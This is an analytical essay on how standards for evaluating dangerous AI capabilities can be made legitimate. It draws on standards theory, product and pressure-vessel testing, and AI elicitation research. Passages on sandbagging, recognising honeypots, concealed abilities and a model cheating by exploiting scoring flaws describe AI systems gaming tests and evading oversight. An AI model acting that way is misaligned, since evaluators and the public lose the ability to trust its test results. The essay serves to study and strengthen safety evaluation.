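# What makes a standard for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities legitimate

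## What an evaluation standard contains, and what legitimacy means here

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as helping a non-expert design and synthesise a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests on their own products, as do government institutes and outside testers. The results can determine whether the public gets access to a model.

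An evaluation standard is a written, agreed specification of how testers run, score, interpret and report a test for dangerous capabilities. It affects many more people than will take part in writing it. A developer may have to delay a product, a biologist may lose a useful tool, and if a dangerous model passes, people who have never heard of the test could be harmed. What would justify asking them all to accept the standard depends partly on what it contains.

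### The parts of a standard

Take a standard for one question: could a model help a person with no training in biology to make a biological weapon?

Drafting begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Here the attacker is a lone novice. Biologists can judge which steps would defeat such a person, where a model's advice might make a difference, and how far existing defences help. Anderljung and colleagues want risk assessments to take defences into account, and they urge DNA synthesis companies to screen for worrying genetic sequences. But a model that offers a novice nothing usable may still save a trained team with a laboratory months of work, so choosing to focus on the novice is a decision about which dangers deserve guarding against.

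Evaluators can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they have to use stand-in tasks, such as written questions on laboratory methods or a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a trial measures uplift, which is how much a model's help increases a person's success at a task. A stand-in has construct validity if it measures the capability it claims to measure, and whether it does is mostly a technical question. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) recall the headlines when GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and remark that practising law is different from passing the exam. Similarly, answering virology questions is different from helping a beginner through a failed experiment.

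Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues hold that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm over what was attainable without the model. The result therefore depends on what other tools the comparison group can use. A trial that gives this group textbooks and a search engine measures what AI adds. If the group may also use last year's chatbot, the trial measures only what the newest model adds to its predecessor. Small, tolerable increases in risk could then add up to a large one that no single test would detect.

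Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, give the model tools, allow it many attempts or train it further on the subject. They can also remove its trained refusals, since a test of the model as released gives little information about a stolen copy. Testers can find out by experiment which of these methods raise the score, but when to stop depends on how much skill, money and patience the standard's drafters assume an attacker has. Low effort produces a low score, which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

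Even scoring, which seems the most technical part of a standard, requires a value judgment. Suppose that 50 novices work with the model and 50 without it, and that 20 of those with the model finish the task against 12 of those without. The success rates are 40% and 24%, so the measured uplift is 16 percentage points. With groups this small, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points (the square root of 0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50), and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +34. The result is therefore compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles a novice's chances. If the standard sets the limit at 20 points, the model passes on the central estimate and fails on the upper end of the interval. A statistician can compute the interval, but which point in it should count depends on whether the developer or the public ought to bear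 the uncertainty.

That limit of 20 points is the threshold, the level of measured capability at which a stated consequence follows. Biology alone cannot determine it, because it depends on how bad an attack would be, how many people might attempt one, and what others would lose by going without the model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" should lie.

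What should follow from an evaluation result is a further choice. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release, and they treat inconclusive assessments separately. In the biological example, a middle course might be to withhold detailed laboratory help from the public but give it to vetted researchers. Engineers can test whether such a safeguard works, but whether it justifies the loss to students and small laboratories is a question about who should bear the burden of safety.

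The last part of a standard covers reporting. Another team can repeat the test only if it has the tasks, the prompts and the scoring key, but in biology an attacker might learn from the same material. Anderljung and colleagues want outside assessors to publish their results or pass them to a regulator, with due care for privacy, trade secrets and the spread of dangerous knowledge. Deciding how much scrutiny to give up for secrecy is again a judgment about risk.

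A committee of excellent biologists could agree on every technical point in an evaluation standard and still have no special standing to set its threshold.

### Tests that pass for standards

An evaluation standard is a document from which any competent tester can learn how to test a model and interpret the result. A developer can evaluate its model without a standard, perhaps very well, by writing its own biology questions, running the model on them and publishing the score.

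Abdu and Jacobs think that AI policy no longer makes this distinction. They start from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional organisation. In other technologies, they argue, evaluations assess standards that people have already deliberated over and agreed. In AI, the evaluations come first, and people then talk about them as if they were agreed standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this the "standards metaphor". The metaphor implies that a company that produces a test is as qualified as a standard-setter, and that merely producing tests is evidence of expertise in whatever they cover, from child safety to elections. New tests also appear constantly, with little consensus on which suits which purpose, so a company can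 pick the ones that make it look good.

Much of Abdu and Jacobs's evidence consists of statements on company web pages, in policy documents and in testimony. They cite the Senate testimony of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, who said that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of aeroplanes and cars and called for funding for research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. The passage they quote hardly supports this reading, since Amodei wants the research in order to make a testing and auditing regime effective. Statements like these are good evidence of how companies describe their tests, but weaker evidence that officials defer to companies because of those descriptions.

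A defender of company-made tests can also appeal to history, drawing mostly on Abdu and Jacobs. They grant that standardisation and evaluation have long been intertwined, that nobody can design or enforce a standard without strong evaluation capability, and that older standards also served as marketing and drew complaints about industry's outsized role. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay on standard-setting for advanced AI, describe how standards usually develop in the United States. Loose networks of industry safety experts converge on good practice, and private standard-setting bodies then turn some of that practice into a standard through a consensus process with safeguards such as open participation, balanced representation and a right of appeal. On this account, a company's biology test is not defective because it came before a standard, since it is the kind of practice a standard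 may later draw on.

The reply rebuts part of the argument. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to ensure that standards precede evaluations, which is hard in a young field because a committee cannot know which biology tests deserve adoption until somebody has tried a few. But their point about authority still holds. The consensus process turns practice into a standard, and a company that claims a standard's authority before that process has taken place has not earned it. The process alone does not guarantee much, though. O'Keefe and colleagues list among its drawbacks a higher risk of capture by industry, whose employees are heavily represented in standard-setting bodies, and weak democratic accountability, because the bodies are private.

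### Acceptance and good reasons to accept

"Legitimacy" has two meanings. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it does have that right. Ruling, for them, includes issuing rules and creating incentives to comply. A survey could show whether people believe an institution has the right to rule, but not whether it has that right, which is what people dispute when they argue about the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* similarly distinguishes legitimate authority from merely effective authority. Abdu and Jacobs make the distinction between sociological and normative legitimacy when they write that evaluations now confer legitimacy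 "in practice, not normatively".

An evaluation standard is legitimate in the normative sense if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Every developer might adopt a biology standard because it is easy to pass, which would give nobody else a reason to trust it. Most people might also reject a well-made standard.

Buchanan and Keohane require reasons that are "content-independent", meaning that they hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule he finds silly. In the biological example, a developer who finds the 20-point threshold too strict and a biosecurity specialist who finds it too lax may both have reason to go along with it if it came about in the right way. Without such reasons, each will respect only the threshold they would have chosen, and there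 will be no common threshold.

Legitimacy is deliberately a lower bar than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree about what justice demands and that progress towards it needs working institutions, so supporting only perfectly just ones would be self-defeating. The question of legitimacy does not arise for pure coordination, such as which side of the road to drive on, where any choice will do. Some parts of an evaluation standard, such as the layout of the report, are pure coordination, but the threshold and the choice of which end of a confidence interval should count are not.

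Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which issue rules to states. Technical standards are often voluntary. In *Promoting legitimacy in technical standardization*, Werle and Iversen (2006) argue that voluntary standards in information and communication technology also require some kind of democratic legitimacy, rejecting the objection that a standard nobody has to follow needs no right to rule. O'Keefe and colleagues add the practical reason that legislators often write existing private standards into law by reference, so a standard that developers were free to ignore can later bind them.

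### Three sources of legitimacy

Political theorists have mostly developed their accounts of what makes a standard acceptable by studying governments. Scharpf (2004) argues in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* that the exercise of power needs legitimating when it goes against the preferences or interests of the people it affects, and that a democratic system can do this in two ways. Input-oriented arguments appeal to the collective preferences of the governed, and so depend on who takes part, while output-oriented arguments appeal to their common interests, and so depend on how good the results are.

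Each has a weakness that an evaluation standard would inherit. Participation is easy to justify when the participants want the same thing. Scharpf (1998) points out that "the people" may instead be an association of groups with conflicting interests, and that one response is to seek the widest possible agreement among those affected. Developers and the potential victims of an attack have such conflicting interests, and they might broadly agree only on a threshold so loose that it never constrains anyone.

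Good results are also hard to interpret. If no biological attack follows the release of a model that passed, the threshold may have been right, or nobody may have tried. Outsiders can check parts of the output, such as whether two laboratories get the same score, but the event that matters most is an attack, which everyone hopes never to observe. A body that sets such standards will therefore find it hard to earn legitimacy from its results alone.

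That makes the process in between important. Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls it "throughput" and treats it as a separate criterion, assessed by the process's efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation with interest groups. She observes that public perceptions of legitimacy rise and fall with the amount of participation and the quality of the results, whereas people tend to notice the process mainly when it is bad, because corrupt, incompetent or biased practice casts doubt on the participation and the results as well. In the biological example, a large committee and sound biology would reassure few people if they learned that a developer's employees had quietly chosen the scoring rule.

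*Legitimacy of ICT Standardization* (Kanevskaia, 2023) extends the framework from governments to technical standards, and treats Schmidt's three sources as the most relevant ones for that field. Werle and Iversen had earlier observed that discussion of the legitimacy deficit in standards bodies focused on input, while the bodies themselves pursued output by trying to write standards that diverse groups would regard as good. To do this, the bodies considered non-technical and non-commercial values without directly involving the growing variety of people who hold them. It is an open question whether that is enough for AI, because a committee of specialists can try to allow for the interests of people living near a possible attack, but those people have no way to correct the committee if it misjudges their interests.

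Buchanan and Keohane propose tests for an institution's legitimacy that overlap with this scheme. They look at whether the institution avoids persisting in serious injustices, whether it delivers benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed, and whether it follows its professed procedures and goals. They do not treat these as strictly necessary conditions, but an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it does so. It is sensible to treat criteria for evaluation standards the same way.

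### Four criteria

The demand for legitimacy is not new. Anderljung and colleagues listed "legitimate" alongside "standardized" and "objective" among the properties that evaluations of dangerous capabilities should acquire as the field matured. They meant that when an evaluation involves difficult trade-offs, the decision should come from a process "grounded in legitimate sources of governance". This rightly applies the requirement to the trade-offs, but it doesn't specify which sources of governance are legitimate. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the demand did not come only from critics of the industry.

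Four criteria would give it content:

- Independent experts, whose position does not depend on the outcome, should have a central part in writing the standard.
- The scientific input should be broad enough to cover every field on which the test depends, and to include people who disagree.
- Parties that gain or lose money according to what the standard requires should not have the deciding role.
- The requirements should be precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer has met them.

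No single authority issued these as a list. Anderljung and colleagues recommend independent expertise and a wide range of interest groups to protect against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Abdu and Jacobs, as well as O'Keefe and colleagues, are concerned about interested parties, but neither group proposes to exclude industry. The "no deciding role" rule is stricter than most existing practice. O'Keefe and colleagues claim precision as a main benefit of standards, which restate vague or varied practice in a form clear enough for law.

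Independent expertise mainly improves the quality of the result, and secondarily the fairness of the process. Broad scientific input also improves the result, by catching errors that one discipline would miss, and it widens participation a little. The limit on interested parties protects the process, where Schmidt's asymmetry makes a failure most harmful. Precision makes the process accountable, since nobody can hold a developer to a requirement that two honest readers would apply differently.

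The four criteria cover public participation least. Anderljung and colleagues include consumer representatives in the minimum membership they propose for standard-setting, and Abdu and Jacobs want procedures that represent the public interest in particular. A biology standard could meet all four criteria even if its threshold were based on how much risk a few dozen specialists think other people should run.

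## How standards for physical products work, and where AI testing differs

Committees that write standards for boilers, toys and electrical plugs also decide how much risk other people run, and most people live with the results without knowing the committees exist. These committees are a natural model for writing acceptable standards for AI testing, but whether AI testers can copy them depends on why the process works for products.

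### The rules for making a product standard

The most widely shared rules come from the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2000 its Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for international standards, which appear in full in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

- Transparency: a standards body should announce new work early, supply the draft on request, and allow time for written comments, which it should then take into account.
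- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member should be able to join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from the proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and should try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards should respond to regulatory needs, markets and science, and should where possible specify performance instead of design.
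- Coherence: standards bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development dimension: standards bodies should look for practical ways to help developing countries take part, so that the process does not exclude them in fact while admitting them on paper.

Weiss (2016) concludes that a standard counts as international because of the process used to write it, regardless of the name of the body that wrote it. His article appeared in the magazine of ASTM, a private American standards body that benefits from this reading, but the six principles support him, since they list procedures and name no approved bodies. They are meant to prevent unnecessary barriers to trade. They forbid favouring particular suppliers but don't limit the influence of suppliers as a group. A committee of manufacturers from every continent could come close to meeting all six if it considered everyone else's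 comments fairly.

American rules go further on this point. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards. Its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) oblige them to give due process to anyone with a "direct and material interest" in a standard, who may state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal. No single interest category, person or organisation may dominate. ANSI defines dominance as shutting out fair consideration of other views through "superior leverage, strength, or representation".

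ANSI also has a balance rule, which limits the share of committee seats that one interest group may hold. Committees classify their members by the interests of their employers or sponsors, and must at least consider separate categories for producers, users and the general interest. No category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on any other committee.

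On a safety committee of 30, producers can hold up to 10 seats. ANSI's example of consensus is a vote in which a majority of the members take part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. If all 30 vote, approval takes 20 votes, so 10 producers can neither adopt a standard alone nor block one that everybody else supports. But if only 16 members vote, including all 10 producers, approval takes 11 votes, and the producers need only one ally. ANSI requires that absent members get the chance to vote, which helps, but they still need time to read the drafts, and small charities, unlike companies, often can't pay staff to do that.

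The one-third limit is also flexible. ANSI describes it as the historical criterion for balance. A committee that doesn't meet it must seek out the missing interests, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for that committee. Nobody has to test for dominance until an interested party complains in writing. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the requirements remain in effect unchanged.

In the European Union, following a standard also has a legal effect. *European standardisation policy*, an overview by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, traces this to a reform called the New Approach. Under it, EU laws define only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards specify them in detail. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, gives the example of a law that says a toy must be safe but leaves it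 to the standard to list the tests a manufacturer must carry out. About 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised.

The European Commission requests such a standard from one of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. Experts from industry, public authorities, consumer and environmental organisations, workers' representatives and universities write the technical content, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Commission checks that the work stays within its request, according to *Common Specifications*, a brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). A reference to the finished standard then appears in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees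 must show why. A manufacturer may use another method but must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

Under Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, and the European Commission must then decide how to respond. The system that writes the standards is still "privately-run", according to the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025).

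### Why manufacturers sit at the table

Manufacturers know how they build a product, how it tends to fail and what a stricter test would cost. They also have to follow whatever standard the committee adopts, so their objections can show that a test will not work in a factory. Without them, a committee could easily write a standard that nobody can follow.

The division of labour between law and standards limits what manufacturers can do with their seats on standards committees. A European Commission handbook quotes a 2010 resolution in which the European Parliament insisted that legislators define the essential requirements precisely and that standardisers confine themselves to "the technical means" of reaching them. If that division holds, a manufacturer can influence how laboratories test toys for safety, but not whether toys must be safe.

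Other committee members also know enough to contradict the manufacturers. A chemical company that buys pressure vessels employs its own engineers and suffers when a vessel bursts, and an insurer that pays for the damage wants a strict test. If the committee gets a standard wrong, vessels leak or burst where inspectors, courts and newspapers can see them. Manufacturers have sometimes corrupted product standards despite these checks, but the checks explain why having industry on the committee is usually tolerable.

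The case for giving manufacturers seats on a standards committee therefore depends on conditions outside the committee. For physical products, a legislature has already set the aim, some buyers understand the product, and failures come to light. If a standard for dangerous AI capabilities lets its drafters set the threshold, they choose the aim as well as the means, and a developer on the committee has a say in both.

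### From requirement to pass mark

A pressure vessel is a closed container for gas or liquid under pressure, such as the tank on an air compressor or a reactor in a chemical plant. It must not leak or burst in use. Suppose a buyer orders a steel cylinder for gas at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and plans to run it hot. The stress in the wall is about *pr*/*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the wall thickness. With a radius of 500 mm and a wall of 5 mm, 10 bar (1 megapascal, or MPa) produces a stress of 100 MPa.

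To pass the standard water test in the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), an ordinary vessel must withstand at least 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, multiplied by a correction for temperature. The correction is needed because the test is done cold, and steel is stronger cold than hot. If a vessel's maximum working pressure is 10 bar, and the code allows its steel a stress of 138 MPa at room temperature and 120 MPa at the working temperature, the correction is 138/120, or 1.15, and the test pressure is 1.3 × 10 × 1.15 = 14.95 bar. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive requires 1.43 times the maximum pressure or 1.25 times the maximum load in service with temperature taken into account, whichever is larger. For this vessel, that gives about 14.4 bar.

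The tester fills the vessel with water, because compressed gas would release far more energy if the wall gave way. After raising the pressure to 14.95 bar, the tester may lower it to 11.5 bar to inspect the joints. If the vessel leaks, the manufacturer must repair it and test it again. At 14.95 bar, the stress in the wall is about 150 MPa, well below the roughly 260 MPa at which a common steel of this kind starts to deform permanently, so the test does not damage a sound vessel.

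A careless tester who follows the procedure will get much the same result as a keen one. Any calibrated gauge can measure the pressure. Stress rises in proportion to pressure, so a vessel that holds at 14.95 bar would also have held at any lower pressure. Measurements of the steel justify applying the result of a cold test to hot use. The multiple of 1.3 is a judgement, but ASME chose it after decades of experience with vessels in service, having used 1.5 until 1999. The test shows the vessel's strength only on that day, so inspectors return later to look for corrosion.

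### What a failed task leaves open

To test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, evaluators might give it programs that contain buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. A standard might let the model pass if it exploits fewer than half of these flaws.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how results changed on CyberSecEval 2, a real test of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and working steps, known as scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Under the imagined standard, the model would have passed comfortably and then failed badly without any change to the model itself, whereas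 a steel vessel does not become stronger when it is tested with a different pump or gauge.

Both tests establish a lower bound. The vessel can withstand at least 14.95 bar, and the model can exploit at least 71% of the flaws in that set. The buyer of a vessel needs a lower bound because a weak vessel is dangerous. A model is more dangerous the more it can do, so the public needs an upper bound on its abilities. A model's failure at a task doesn't show that it is unable to do the task, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot provide an upper bound because evaluators have no principled way of telling whether their elicitation has drawn out everything the model can do.

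Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Their evidence on elicitation comes mainly from a model that is now old, but their logic does not depend on the model's age. They accept that, to judge whether criminals could misuse a model, evaluators only need to find more of its capabilities than the criminals could. Evaluators have an advantage because they can test versions without trained refusals, but they lose it if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this advantage would be enough against a well-funded state. They also think it extremely likely that the evaluations of their time missed important routes to harm.

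A standard therefore has to specify the attacker it assumes and the time, tools and access that evaluators should have. A developer who wants a passing result has a reason to stop testing early, so someone without that interest needs the authority to decide when the evaluators have tried hard enough.

A related difficulty is that "ability to help with a cyberattack" is an abstract construct that evaluators must infer from performance on tasks. These tasks can't be ranked by a single quantity, as loads on a vessel can be ranked by pressure, and a model may solve a hard task but fail an easy one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a 60% score on a fixed set of questions predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but that real tasks do not come from that set. Nobody has an equivalent of the temperature correction to predict success in a real attack from a test score.

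Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, separate AI systems built for one task from general-purpose models. A task-specific system, such as one that predicts which borrowers will repay, can be tested much like a physical product. Its purpose determines what to measure, evaluators can define the inputs it will meet, and different teams can reproduce the result by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model, which developers train to learn the structure of text without a particular use in mind, lacks these properties. Evaluators then measure general abilities that are often only weakly connected to performance on real tasks.

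Their argument applies only partly to dangerous capabilities, because the threat model supplies a target even though the developer never intended the use. The lack of a defined scope is a more serious problem, since nobody can list in advance all the ways an attacker might approach the model. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects instead of the technical properties of models, and strengthening constraints at every step leading to a harm. In biology, that would favour measures such as screening DNA orders. Such measures could make a wrong test result less dangerous, but a developer would still have to judge before release what its model might add to an attack.

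### Tests that a model may recognise, and tests that age

A vessel behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing it, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that an AI system might detect that it is being tested for a skill such as hacking and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. They give no measurements of how often this happens. Training a model on examples of the dangerous task may bring out a skill that it would otherwise hold back, but only where humans already have such examples. Evaluators can also build a "honeypot", a situation in which the system could apparently do harm unobserved. Harmful behaviour there is important evidence, but good behaviour may only mean that the system recognised the trap. A standard therefore has to specify how closely a test should resemble ordinary use, and what evaluators should do when they find signs that the system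 recognised the test.

Test results for AI models also go out of date faster than those for steel vessels. Corrosion weakens a vessel at a rate that inspectors can measure. A model's test result may become misleading even though its weights haven't changed, because somebody has found a better way to use the model. For example, CyberSecEval 2 appeared in April 2024, and the Naptime results followed in June.

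Product standards develop more slowly than AI. On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes that would cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Even four years is longer than ChatGPT had been available to the public at that point. The Commission also wants clearer deadlines, clearer rules for the fallback specifications that apply when a standard is not ready, wider use of outside technical specifications under set conditions, and a role for other standards organisations where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Parliament and the member states have not yet approved these changes.

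Developers have tried to address the ageing problem by testing for precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks a precursor, they assume they can safely keep developing it until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill may be smaller than expected, or that a single improvement may produce both at once. A testing schedule is only as good as the evidence for that gap, so the drafters of a standard need to ask for that evidence as well as a test date.

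### Harm without a record

Boiler makers learned from explosions, including one that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. ASME completed its first boiler code about ten years later. An AI testing standard meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks has no similar record of failures to draw on.

A clean record doesn't prove much either. Suppose 30 models have passed a test and no catastrophic attack has followed any of the releases. If each release had carried an independent 10% chance of such an attack, the probability of seeing none would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 95% confidence, thirty clean releases can therefore rule out only a risk of about 10% or more per release, and even a small fraction of that would be intolerable. A committee will have to argue from uplift trials, near misses and expert judgement, and someone outside it needs to be able to challenge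 the argument.

The people at risk also differ. The buyer of a vessel can refuse a bad one and often has workers standing next to it, whereas the victims of a biological attack may never have bought anything from the AI developer, whose customers may well prefer a less cautious model. ANSI mentions a "directly affected public" among the further categories that a committee might add, but does not require one. For an AI standard, a user category made up of companies that buy access to models would not represent the people at risk, so the public needs either its own seats or a legislature that sets the threshold on its behalf.

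Finally, far fewer people have inside knowledge of an AI model than of a physical product. Universities, insurers and buyers employ people who know steel, and any of them can acquire a vessel and cut it open. With the most capable closed models, the developer holds the weights, the training data and the versions without trained refusals, and evaluators depend on it for access. A developer with one seat could dominate a committee if the other members knew only what it chose to tell them. ANSI's definition of dominance includes "leverage", so it would cover this, but a limit on seats would not prevent it. Outsiders need a right of access to the model and to the developer's own test results.

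| Difference | Pressure vessel | Dangerous-capability test | What the process must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Pressure, a physical quantity | An abstract ability inferred from tasks | Evidence that the tasks represent real attacks |
| What the result establishes | Enough strength, which is what safety requires | Some ability, when safety requires a limit on it | A specified attacker and level of effort |
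| Behaviour under test | The same as in use | Possibly different from use | Realistic tests and checks for recognition |
| How long the result lasts | Years, with inspections | Sometimes months | Quick revision and retesting |
| Record of failures | Many accidents to learn from | No record for the rare catastrophe | Indirect evidence that outsiders can challenge |
| Who suffers harm | Often the buyer or its workers | Mostly people who are not customers | Representation of the public |
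| Who has the knowledge | Makers, buyers, insurers and universities | Mainly developers | A right of access for outsiders |

### One model, three results

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of the runs. A model cheats when it gets a result accepted without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Depending on how METR scored those runs, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

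An invented example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on the other 30. If evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40%. If they exclude those runs, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If they count cheating as success, as the scoring program did, the rate is 70%. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. When the success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate greatly changes the estimated horizon.

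There is a case for each of the three rules. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense because the model has not shown that it can do the task. Leaving the run out makes sense because the model may still be able to do it. Finding a flaw in a scoring program is also a skill that might be useful in a cyberattack, so a cautious evaluator may hesitate to record the run as a failure. The right rule depends on the question. A company deciding whether to trust the model with a month's work would want to know what it can do without cheating. Someone concerned about dangerous capabilities has more reason to look at the high figure.

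Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, roughly a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the threshold on the lowest of METR's figures and well above it on the other two. If the threshold were 100 hours, only the highest figure would trigger the safeguards. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so whoever writes the scoring rule largely determines the result. A developer with early access to its model could know which rule favoured it before the committee voted. Drafters can reduce this risk by fixing the rule before the test and requiring evaluators to publish the results under the alternatives. The vessel test hardly raises this problem, because nobody would propose three ways of counting a reading from a gauge the manufacturer had rigged.

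### Does the contrast hold?

Some physical products have behaved differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with "defeat devices", software that used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The case had several features that are supposed to be peculiar to AI: the product could detect a test, most of the people who breathed the fumes were not Volkswagen's customers, and only the company knew what its software did.

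Researchers exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving the cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later added road tests to its approval rules. AI evaluators can do something similar by making tests resemble ordinary use and comparing the results with records of how models behave after release. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software responsible, so investigators could look for the instructions and hold people accountable. A model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no line of code that showed this. The researchers could also compare the laboratory figure with the cars' true emissions on the road. Evaluators can't responsibly make the same comparison for biological attacks, because they would have to let a model assist a real one to see whether it does better than it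 did in the test.

Defenders of the product analogy can also point to crash testing. A crash-test dummy stands in for a human body, and "protection from injury" is a construct as well. Manufacturers have also designed cars to score well on the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings for a particular collision on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. What AI tests measure is therefore more abstract only by degree, though the difference is considerable because crash researchers can compare their scores with injuries on real roads. The case also shows the value of a testing body whose funders lose money when cars are unsafe. Few organizations have both a similar interest in the safety of AI systems and the means to test them.

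Aviation is a stronger precedent for rare disasters. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is more than 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate that rate through test flights. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backup systems. Software does not wear out at a known rate, so regulators rely mainly on a demanding development process. Aviation, like AI, therefore has to address possible catastrophes without accident statistics. But aircraft engineers can check each piece of software against a specification of what it should do, whereas no one specified in advance everything a general-purpose model would be able to do.

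Safe testing offers a precedent for working without an upper bound. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies that a burglary-resistant safe has withstood skilled attack with specified tools for a stated working time, such as 15 or 30 minutes. No laboratory can certify that a safe will keep out every burglar. An evaluation standard could similarly report that a team with given expertise, tools and access failed to get dangerous help from a model in 500 hours. Barnett and Thiergart think that testing for misuse can work in principle when it makes claims about a particular kind of attacker, as this one would. The result would go out of date sooner than a safe's rating, because anyone who finds a better method can publish it to everyone with access to the model.

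Most of the differences between AI testing and product testing are therefore differences of degree. AI tests are more abstract than most product tests and go out of date sooner, there is less of a record of failures, more of the harm falls on third parties, and developers hold more of the knowledge. Product standard-setting already has remedies for each of these problems, including faster procedures, public representatives and independent laboratories, but AI testing requires stronger versions of them. For misuse by people, the lack of an upper bound is also a difference of degree, as long as the standard specifies the kind of attacker.

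AI testing differs in kind from testing physical products when the danger is the model's own behaviour. A safe cannot help the burglar or hold back during a test. A model acting on its own might use abilities that evaluators failed to elicit, and it may have concealed them, so specifying an attacker no longer helps. A more balanced committee would not change that. A standard for this kind of danger should treat a dangerous result as a reason to act and a clean result as weak evidence of safety, and it should require safeguards that still work if the clean result is wrong.

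## Independent experts: what independence requires

"Independent experts" can mean the people who write an evaluation standard or the third-party evaluators who apply it to a model. The public debate in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about evaluators, because several developers had promised to give them access. Independence matters for both groups, and a lack of it in either one undermines the other's work.

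### Writing the test and running it

In the biological example, the standard's writers choose the comparison group, the 20-point threshold and which point in the confidence interval counts. A writer who depends on a developer can help the developer's model pass before anyone has tested it, for instance by letting the comparison group use last year's chatbot. An honest evaluator who then runs the trial will report a small uplift, and the evaluator's good reputation will make this misleading result more credible.

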